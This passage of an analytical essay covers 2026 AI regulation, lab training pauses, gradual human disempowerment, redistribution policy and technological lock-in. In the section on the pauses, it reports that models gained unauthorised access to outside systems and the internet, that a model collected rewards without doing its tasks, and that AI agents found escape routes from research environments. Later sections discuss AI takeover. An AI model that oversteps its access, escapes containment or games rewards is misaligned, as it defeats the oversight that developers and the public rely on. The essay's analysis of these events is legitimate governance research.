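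In an older European case, a regulator had a clearer effect on the product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Despite these changes, the restored chatbot was much the same as the one available elsewhere.

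China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, and required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. The companies withdrew a use of AI that they were still technically able to sell. This is the most direct effect of any of these rules, though it is limited to a narrow group of products.

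The United States has no comparable national law. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law on audits. These laws resemble the European one more than their separate origins suggest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, points out that the companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Because legislators drew partly on the same few companies' work, governance can converge through imitation as well as through competition.

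On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignores it breaks no law. It will be hard to tell whether the accord changes anything, because some companies had already let outsiders review their systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had piloted a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year.

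A developer can face a large fine under EU law for conduct that would only break a promise at the US federal level. But these rules mostly concern dangerous models, personal data and emotional dependence. None of them determines whether an insurer may replace its clerks with AI, so even strict enforcement could leave that decision to the market.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI recounts, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

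Anthropic replaced this approach on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), which puts its commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic explains in the policy that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". The earlier version had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. But the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and a careful company that stopped alone might leave AI development to careless ones.

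Whether a pause by one developer reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If one developer pauses and the others don't change, the chance falls to about 2 percent, so the pause removes a third of the risk. But if the other two win its customers, hurry, and now run a risk of 1.5 percent each, the total is 1 − 0.985², which is about 3 percent again. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has measured how rivals would respond.

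This is a strong example of Dafoe's point, because a company founded by people who worried about AI's dangers gave up a restraint and cited its competitors as the reason. It doesn't prove that competition left Anthropic no alternative. The company might have survived a pause, and the argument also suited a business that wanted to keep growing. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, and it had issued three more versions by the end of May.

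### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training anyway. In July 2026 they disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. They then paused mostly reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
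|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Resumed with tighter security and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Restarted, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
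| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports the first two pauses, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the restart. A second reason for OpenAI's caution in August was evidence that its new model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems by itself.

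According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused the riskier environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Some of these environments were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. Nolan (2026) reported a broader pause in Fortune, writing that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

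Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had begun to collect rewards without doing the assigned tasks properly. In April, after dropping its pledge to pause, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic was evidently still willing to slow down without the pledge, at least when its own engineers could see a problem.

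OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that, during the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and that it closed the several ways out they found. METR and Redwood had also found weaknesses when they did their own review, but the Straits Times notes that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of much of what changed during the pause.

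OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of restraint, because the model was nearly finished. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that OpenAI planned to release it in October. If so, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. OpenAI insisted that the successor behave better, which business customers also want, but not that it be harmless. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the successor its Critical rating for cybersecurity.

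### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated the best models have over open-weight ones. Work on other models continued. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI cut the chips assigned to Astra-class models by about 59 percent in the week after it restricted those models in August, and raised the chips assigned to other models by about 17 percent. If Astra-class models had started with 25 of every 100 chips, they would have lost about 15 and the others would have gained about 13, so OpenAI would have left very little computing power idle.

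OpenAI said that the new security work had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause in the first days can fairly be described as a stop for repairs, which any company might have made after its own agents had broken into its research infrastructure. That description fits the later decisions less well, because OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for weeks after other training had resumed, and no law required it to.

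A lasting cost is better evidence of choice than a short interruption. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the model use it monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run about a fifth more of the same work for the same money. If OpenAI is still paying for the monitoring in three years, while less careful rivals are gaining on it, that will be stronger evidence that it can resist competition than a two-week pause.

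Neither company faced that test in 2026, because they paused within weeks of each other and neither fell far behind. Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down at one company and slowing down across the industry, and in August it called for a verifiable way to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown as soon as possible. Its reason was that one developer can do little alone, the same reason it gave in February for weakening its pledge.

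### Evidence that would show more

If one country adopts a rule two years before its neighbour, the two will look different until the neighbour catches up. To tell a delay from a lasting difference, researchers would have to follow the same measure in similar places for much longer.

Suppose insurers in two rich countries can buy the same claims system, but only one country requires a person to review every refused claim. After the rule begins, people review 80 percent of refusals in that country, because some insurers break the rule, and 20 percent in the other. If the gap of 60 percentage points halves every year, it will be below 2 points after five years, and the rule will only have delayed a common result. If the gap is still near 60 points after five years, the two countries will have kept different arrangements with the same technology.

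Researchers would also need to know what the gap costs. If the systems still made so many mistakes that human review paid for itself, insurers in the first country would have reason to keep reviewers anyway, and the rule would explain little of the difference. The evidence that the rule mattered would be much stronger if full automation were clearly cheaper and the country still kept its reviewers. The number of clerks per million claims, and the number of trainees among them, would show whether the reviewers were really assessing claims or only approving the system's decisions.

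For companies, the most informative event would be a pause that continued after a competitor had released a better model and begun to take customers, because investors, staff and the board would then all have reasons to end it. If the pause lasted until the company had met a standard it had published beforehand, and outside reviewers confirmed this, the company would have kept to its choice under competitive pressure that could well have reversed it.

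## Would people lose power whoever owned and governed AI?

The rules and pauses of 2026 came about partly because companies and governments still need people. AI companies need engineers, who can resign, and governments need taxpayers, who can usually vote. If AI could do nearly all human work, owners and governments might have little reason to keep serving everyone else, and who the owners were or what the law said might not matter for long.

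*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. In their account, people lose influence without anyone planning it, because firms, governments and individuals follow ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent and even lead to human extinction.

### Why institutions serve people

People sometimes act deliberately to keep an economy or a state serving their interests, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that firms and governments depend on people, and so have to give people some of what they want. This implicit alignment is unplanned, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

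In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. A worker can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because someone pays for her own work. If AI did the work instead, the wages would stop, and businesses would have less reason to make what she wants.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, where ideas and habits compete to spread. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so an idea that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to content could keep a harmful idea going without human hosts. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models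 could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it entertaining.

The state depends on people for obedience as well as taxes. Even a dictator needs police officers, who have families among the people they control and may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that the need for taxes and soldiers pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens.

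Many rulers have also needed people's work and treated them terribly. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants to the land. Work gives people power only if they can withhold it, and whether they can depends on law and force as well as on how much somebody needs them.

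### From lost work to lost power

The argument moves from what AI can do to who has power, and different steps depend on different facts.

| Step | Rests mainly on | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all human work at lower cost | Capability | Some essential tasks still need people |
| Firms, media companies and governments use it in place of people | Deployment | Laws or contracts that keep people in the work |
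| The displaced workers receive little of the income | Ownership | Widely held shares |
| Governments don't make up the loss | Governance | Taxes, payments and secure political rights |
| Governments can manage without people's taxes and service | Deployment and governance | Human police, soldiers and officials |
| Those who gain in one area use their power in the others | Ownership and governance | Limits on lobbying and on control of the media |

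Even if AI capabilities would have arrived anyway, that supports only the top row. For deployment, Kulveit and colleagues rely on the competitive pressure Dafoe describes and on AI's lower costs. Training a person takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for machines, although a legislature could change that.

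The last row is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution will make up for the failure of another. The state can restrain companies, but companies also influence the state, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Government help can also leave people more vulnerable. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, they depend on it for their income just as it stops relying on their taxes.

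Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $20,000 on housing, food and energy. Its income doubles and most goods become very cheap, but demand from data centres and automated factories raises the price of land and power until the same housing, food and energy cost five times as much, taking the household's entire $100,000 income.

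If AI systems reliably follow instructions, their owners could become extremely powerful while everyone else loses influence. The owners would lose control too only if AI work became too fast and complicated for them to follow, and those who slowed down to check it lost out to those who didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, but that outcome requires more assumptions than the claim that ordinary workers would lose their leverage.

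How much workers lose depends heavily on how complete automation is. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which production requires both physical equipment and thinking done by either people or AI. In this model, if some essential tasks still require people, human work becomes the scarce input and labour keeps a substantial share of income in the long run. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero. Almost complete automation could therefore leave workers far better off than complete automation, provided that enough displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks.

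### A weaker bargain before anyone is replaced

An AI capability can weaken people's bargaining position before anyone uses it. Suppose a clerk and an insurer together produce output worth 100. If they can't agree on a wage, the clerk can earn 20 elsewhere and the insurer gets nothing. In equal-split bargaining, each side receives what it could get without the other, plus half of what remains. That leaves 80 to split, so the clerk earns 20 + 40 = 60.

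Now suppose an AI system becomes available that would yield the insurer 70 without the clerk. They still produce more together, so she keeps her job, but only 10 remains to divide. She earns 20 + 5 = 25. In general, if the joint output is Y, her alternative is a and the insurer's is b, her wage is

w = (Y + a − b)/2.

Her pay falls by 0.5 each time the AI system improves enough to raise b by 1. Once b exceeds 80, the insurer does better without her. Until then, a survey would find no AI in the office, even though AI could already have cut her pay by more than half.

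A law that forbids the insurer to replace her with AI reduces b to zero and restores her wage to 60. If the insurer thinks it has an even chance of evading the law, its alternative is worth 35 on average and her wage is 42.5. If she owned the AI system and the insurer had no access to another, she could earn 70 without the insurer, and her share would be 85. The same capability can therefore leave her with 25, 60 or 85, depending on the law and who owns the AI.

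The harder problem is who would uphold the law. When the AI system is worth 70, the insurer would gain 35 from repeal and the clerk would lose 35, so they have equal reason to lobby. If the system improves until it is worth 150, the insurer would gain 110 from repeal, because it would earn 150 without the law and 40 with it. The clerk would lose 40, because she could still earn 20 elsewhere. So as AI improves, employers have more to spend on getting the law repealed. Kulveit and colleagues warn more generally that the more value is lost to a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

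The insurer could instead offer her 50 a year to accept repeal. She would then have 70 and the insurer 100, so both would be better off than under the law. But once the law was gone, she would have to trust the insurer, or a government that taxed it, to keep paying. A government that still needed her taxes and her work would have a reason to make sure she was paid.

### Skills that nobody pays for

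Expectations about AI can weaken workers further. When people think AI will soon do a job, they stop training for it and employers stop paying for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Suppose a worker can train as a claims specialist for $30,000, which would raise her pay by $5,000 a year. If the job lasts ten years, the training brings in $50,000 and is worth the money. If she expects AI to take over after five years, it brings in only $25,000, so she doesn't train. Five years later the AI system may still be worse than a good specialist, but the insurer can't find one and buys the system anyway, so the forecast comes true partly because people believed it.

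This effect depends on what people believe about a capability, so it could begin even if they were wrong. It also depends on who pays for training. An insurer won't train a clerk it may not need in five years, but a public fund might, because the public also benefits from having people who can check the machines.

### Why owning shares might not be enough

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owning capital would not protect people from losing power, even if they owned all of it at the start and the transition to AI were peaceful. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two hundred years.

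One reason is that factories and railways replaced land as the valuable kind of capital. Aristocrats could in principle have bought a share of everything new, but it's hard to invest in a whole economy when most of the growth comes from firms that don't exist yet. Many of these firms also needed little outside money because they grew from their own profits. Nor could landowners charge industrialists the full value of their sites, because only the industrialists knew what the land was worth for a factory.

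Millidge thinks even a small loss of share in each round of growth would compound. If the original owners capture 99 percent of the wealth in each round, their share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 rounds. He thinks they capture less than half, which would put their share below 1 percent after seven rounds. This calculation overstates how fast their share falls, because it assumes that each round replaces all the old wealth. If the economy doubles and the original owners keep their old wealth and capture half of the new wealth, they still have 75 percent of the total after one round.

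A more serious problem with the comparison is that the aristocrats lost ground to other people. For humanity to lose ground in the same way, AI systems would have to accumulate wealth of their own. They have no general right to own property today, so either a legislature would have to grant them one or they would have to get round the law by acting through people.

Millidge's last reason is that people could legally own everything and still lose the ability to direct it, without any change in property law. Shareholders already have little control over their companies, because managers know far more about the business and care more about it than someone with a small stake in each of thousands of firms. If AI systems managed the companies, they would also be faster and perhaps cleverer than the shareholders.

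Some aristocrats did adapt. The Grosvenor family, which owned the fields where Mayfair and Belgravia now stand, is still one of the richest in Britain. But the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, so in this case wealth outlasted political power. Millidge expects humanity, by contrast, to keep political power longer than economic power. He also expects most people to become much richer in absolute terms, at least during a transition of many decades.

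A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful and gradual handover to AI agents would be much less troubling if they deserved control of the future in the way that children do. This is a disagreement about values, and someone could accept the commenter's argument along with Millidge's whole forecast.

Millidge thinks the outcome is avoidable, and he wants people to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction. He sees little commercial reason to build such agents, since businesses would prefer systems that follow instructions, and he thinks rules requiring human control could stop companies from drifting towards them. His argument shows that owning shares is poor protection on its own, but even on his account the outcome depends on how people deploy and govern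 AI.

### What redistribution could do

Capital is already distributed much more unequally than income. Growiec and colleagues give US Gini indices of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for holdings of public company shares, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means that one person has everything. If AI moves income from wages to capital, inequality will rise unless someone redistributes the income or the capital.

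Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals. In their economic model, AI software eventually becomes abundant because anyone with the hardware can run more copies. Chips and robots remain scarce, so almost all income goes to whoever owns them. A tax on the use of AI models (a token tax) would therefore raise less and less. If software's share of national income fell from 20 percent to 2 percent, a 50 percent tax on it would raise 1 percent of national income instead of 10. The economic model leaves market power largely unspecified, so a company that kept a monopoly on the best AI model might avoid this fall.

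Growiec and colleagues conclude that two policies would work best. One is universal basic capital, which would give everyone an equal holding in companies or a public fund. The other is to tax capital and pay out the money as a universal basic income, an equal, unconditional payment to everyone.

Suppose capital earns 1,000 a year in a country of 100 people, and the richest ten own 90 percent of that capital. Each of those ten receives 90, and each of the other ninety receives about 1.1. If a public fund owns 30 percent of all capital and pays everyone equally, the richest ten receive 66 each and the others about 3.8. A 30 percent tax on capital income, paid out equally, produces the same incomes.

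The policies differ in how easily someone can undo them. A person's basic capital grows with the economy, but a basic income keeps up only if the government keeps raising it. If the government doesn't, and average income grows by 10 percent a year, a payment that starts at 30 percent of average income falls to less than 3 percent of it after 25 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for this kind of slow decline. They also say people must not be able to sell their basic capital, because ownership would then become concentrated again.

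According to Growiec and colleagues, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood found in 2026 that taxes on consumption could raise much of the revenue governments need while wages are still declining. But governments would have to tax capital directly if AI systems eventually used a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that with full automation, a stable world and no great rise in philanthropy, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because owners can move their capital to a country that doesn't tax it.

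In *Dos Capital*, a reply to that essay, Zvi asks why people would still own the capital or make the important decisions in such a world. Growiec and colleagues analyse redistribution only for worlds in which people have avoided an AI takeover, but they also describe an economy in which AI systems own a growing share of the capital. They note that inequality among people might fall in such an economy, so a government that measured only inequality could miss the loss of human influence.

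In Alaska, public ownership of an oil fund has been more secure than the payments residents receive from it. The state has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from the fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete with other spending in each annual budget. Voters later elected a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would provide. The state constitution protects the fund's principal by forbidding the legislature to spend it.

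### States that live on oil

The dispute over Alaska's dividend took place in a democracy whose residents still worked. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask what happens when the powerful don't need people's work at all. They fear that companies and governments will stop investing in ordinary people, just as many resource-rich states neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil or minerals. Drago made the same comparison in an earlier essay with the same title, arguing that employers and governments would no longer earn a return on education. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then replace workers at increasingly senior levels.

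Equatorial Guinea fits the comparison well. Teodoro Obiang took power there in a coup in 1979 and is still president. Companies found large offshore oil fields in the 1990s, and income per person soon became one of the highest in Africa, but much of the population stayed poor.

Norway is the standard counterexample. The state takes most of the profit from its oil fields and saves much of it in a fund that owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Yet Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Eltaher, in *The Resource Curse*, attributes its success to strong institutions that existed before oil was discovered. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave all women the vote in 1913, more than 50 years before companies found its first large oil field in 1969. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from wages,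 but it provides less evidence about whether a country could build them after the money arrives.

Norway also still needs its people. Oil and gas produce roughly a fifth of its output, most adults have jobs, and taxes on wages provide much of the state's revenue. Norwegian workers could bring the country to a halt by striking. Norway is therefore evidence about sudden wealth, not about what happens when a country no longer needs its people.

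The small Gulf monarchies come closer to that. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work and citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. Citizens receive free education and health care, and usually well-paid government jobs, but they can't vote their rulers out. The economy depends on the foreign workers, yet they have far fewer rights. This fits poorly with the simple version of implicit alignment, because legal status protects people in Qatar much better than usefulness does. But the ruling family relies on citizens for political support and to staff the state, so citizens aren't powerless.

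An oil state can build representative institutions and then lose them, as Kuwait did. It has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, and members often challenged ministers, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Citizens kept their benefits, much as people would in the milder kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Scholars still disagree about whether oil itself weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found little sign that they became less democratic when their resource income rose. If they are right, poor institutions may explain both the autocracy and the dependence on oil, and the threat from AI would be smaller in countries with good institutions.

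AI also differs from oil in ways that could help people. An oil field can pay its owner for decades, but a rival can make a leading AI model nearly worthless within months. This competition lowers prices, so users gain much of the value. But owners of scarce chips, electricity and land would be more like oil states. An essay on Laine's blog, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, describes the best case as a richer, more unequal and very static Norway, where everyone lives well but few people can affect the wider world.

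*The Intelligence Curse* proposes developing technology that keeps people economically relevant while strengthening democratic institutions. Strengthening institutions could work even if the technology didn't. Pensioners have little bargaining power as workers, yet most rich democracies protect them well because they vote in large numbers. Their position may still depend on workers, who support the system because they expect to draw a pension one day. Nobody knows whether the right to vote would still protect people if almost no one worked, but pensioners show that people can have political power without earning a wage.

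### The missing resistance

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe people adapting to each change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this makes their scenario unlikely. He says that they and similar writers include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. In his view, a society losing its jobs and influence would notice, argue about the causes and organise. He therefore considers these scenarios technologically determinist, despite their attention to institutions.

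Jedlička's argument starts with how people interpret events. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people may act against AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it can. When a company lays off workers, whether the public blames AI or bad management may matter more than which of them was the cause.

People who share an interpretation can then form movements. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and a movement of people who have lost their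 work or independence. People attached to AI companions could join the loyalists, while those who feel controlled by AI systems could join the other side.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, since countries have different institutions. He thinks the European Union may be better able to protect displaced workers because of its traditions of social security and labour rights. China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it, while the United States gives companies more freedom. He therefore expects several paths, some of them reversible, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a single global loss of power.

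He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI development transforms everything. Their reaction has to change how AI is developed, used or governed, so protest or delay alone would not qualify. People who believe a prediction of human disempowerment could then act to prevent it, making the prediction false.

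Jedlička is right that the scenario needs more conflict. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and say that people can still intervene, but they mention revolution mainly to explain how automated policing might stop it. His point about different countries is a strong objection to the word "global", though countries that protected their people would still have to withstand competition from those that didn't.

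His historical cases are less encouraging. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, but the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, though the courts hanged some rioters and transported hundreds to Australia. In the Hollywood strike, the studios still needed writers.

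Jedlička concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and become more secure as a result. Societies have escaped earlier technological traps, but he warns that this may reflect survivorship bias, since societies that failed to escape would not have survived to record it. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique therefore makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but doesn't show how much more likely a good outcome is.

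### Protest when nobody needs your work

Whether resistance would succeed depends on what people could still withhold. In the bargaining example, an insurer without an AI system earned 40 from the clerk's work and lost all of it if she went on strike. With an AI system, it earned 75 with her and 70 without her, so a strike cost it only 5, and once it had replaced her, she had no work to withhold.

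Tax refusal weakens in the same way. If households pay equal amounts and together provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, a quarter of them can deprive it of 20 percent by refusing to pay. If households provide only 8 percent and AI companies pay nearly all the rest, the same protest costs the government 2 percent. People might still damage power lines or data centres, but sabotage gives a government a reason to arrest them as well as to negotiate.

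Elections can still work if voters don't have jobs, as long as the loser gives up office and officials carry out the winner's laws. But if a government ignored the result, voters would have to rely on strikes, protests and the refusal of officials and soldiers to obey.

Whether a protest succeeds has often depended on whether police and soldiers refused to suppress it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had assembled thousands of armed police and soldiers. Some members of the factory militias had refused to turn out, and nobody gave the order to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated police might not have had to worry whether its forces would obey. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could also help a government predict unrest and stop it before a crowd gathers.

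Developers could train police robots to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controlled the training could undo this. A law requiring people to hold most police posts would be harder to undo quietly. It would also cost much less than keeping people in every office, because the police employ only a small share of all workers. A government might abandon such a rule for its army if a rival state automated first, but it would face less of this pressure over the police, who rarely have to fight a foreign state.

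## When do choices about a technology become hard to reverse?

A law reserving most police posts for people would be easiest to pass while people still fill them. Likewise, many choices about technology begin with several possible arrangements, but years later only one is practical, even though nobody decided against the others. Economists call this lock-in, when an arrangement has become too difficult or expensive to leave, even if another would have worked as well or better.

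### Red and black balls

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) introduces path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Pierson takes the illustration from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who used such processes to study how technologies compete.

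The colours stand for rival technologies or arrangements. A red ball might be an insurer whose AI system drafts decisions for a clerk, and a black ball might be an insurer whose system decides alone. Each added ball is another insurer choosing between the two. The insurer tends to choose the more common arrangement, because software firms support it and newly hired managers already know it.

The first addition moves the red share from one half to either two thirds or one third. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, one addition moves the share by less than a thousandth, so the share settles. But nobody can predict at the start where it will settle. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. With a thousand balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 999 is equally likely.

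Suppose someone who favours red can slip in one extra red ball. If they do this at the start, red's chance of ending up with a majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. If they wait until the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, it rises only to about 51 percent. Once black is ahead by 600 to 400, they would need about 200 extra red balls to make the odds even.

In this simple urn, the two colours can share the market for ever. Often, though, one technology takes nearly the whole market, and a more general urn allows for that by letting the chance of adding a red ball differ from the share of balls that are red. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) traces this version to three groups who found it independently, one of which included Arthur. If an insurer's chance of choosing the leading arrangement is always higher than that arrangement's market share (70 percent when the share is 60 percent,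 for instance), the leader's share keeps growing towards 100 percent.

### Why the leader becomes harder to catch

In the urn model, people copy the majority for no stated reason. Arthur (1983) gives a reason in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*: many technologies improve as more people adopt them. In his model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in an unpredictable order.

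*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, gives a numerical example with two technologies, A and B. With no earlier buyers, each person gets a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten people who have already bought a technology add 1 to its benefit. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. When A leads by 30, a subsidy for B of just over 1 would be enough to get people who prefer B to choose it, but when A leads by 200, the subsidy would have to be more than 18. This is why Arthur says that timing becomes "all-important" for policy when returns increase with adoption.

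The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten purchases, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A keeps improving while B stays at 4. After 90 purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those buyers had chosen it instead.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that an owner of B could foresee this, sell B below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. On their account, people should get locked in only when they can't foresee the outcome or can't coordinate. This is a good objection for products, but it is much weaker for practices such as training junior clerks or having a person review refused claims. Nobody owns those practices, so nobody can profit later from paying insurers to continue them now.

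### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that its designers arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. That machine soon went out of use, but typing schools happened to teach touch-typing first on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. According to David, this kept the better Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s from replacing it.

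Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak came from dubious experiments. They cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, whereas Arthur had repeated a report of 35 percent. The size of the advantage matters because people have to retrain. Someone who types for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day on a keyboard that is 5 percent faster. If retraining takes 100 hours, they would need about four years of working days to recover the time. At 35 percent, they would need less than a year.

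Puffert, who defends the importance of path dependence, accepts that the cost of switching keyboards would exceed the benefit. But he notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools. He also cites an ergonomics expert's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. On this evidence, QWERTY probably won partly by accident, but the loss in efficiency was small.

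Similarly, Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that many claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated". He thinks the path taken was often the likely one anyway, because of its costs and benefits. In Arthur's model, if every buyer gets a benefit of 10 from petrol cars and 2 from electric ones, and both improve at the same rate, the order in which buyers arrive makes no difference. Early accidents decide the result only when the options are fairly close in value.

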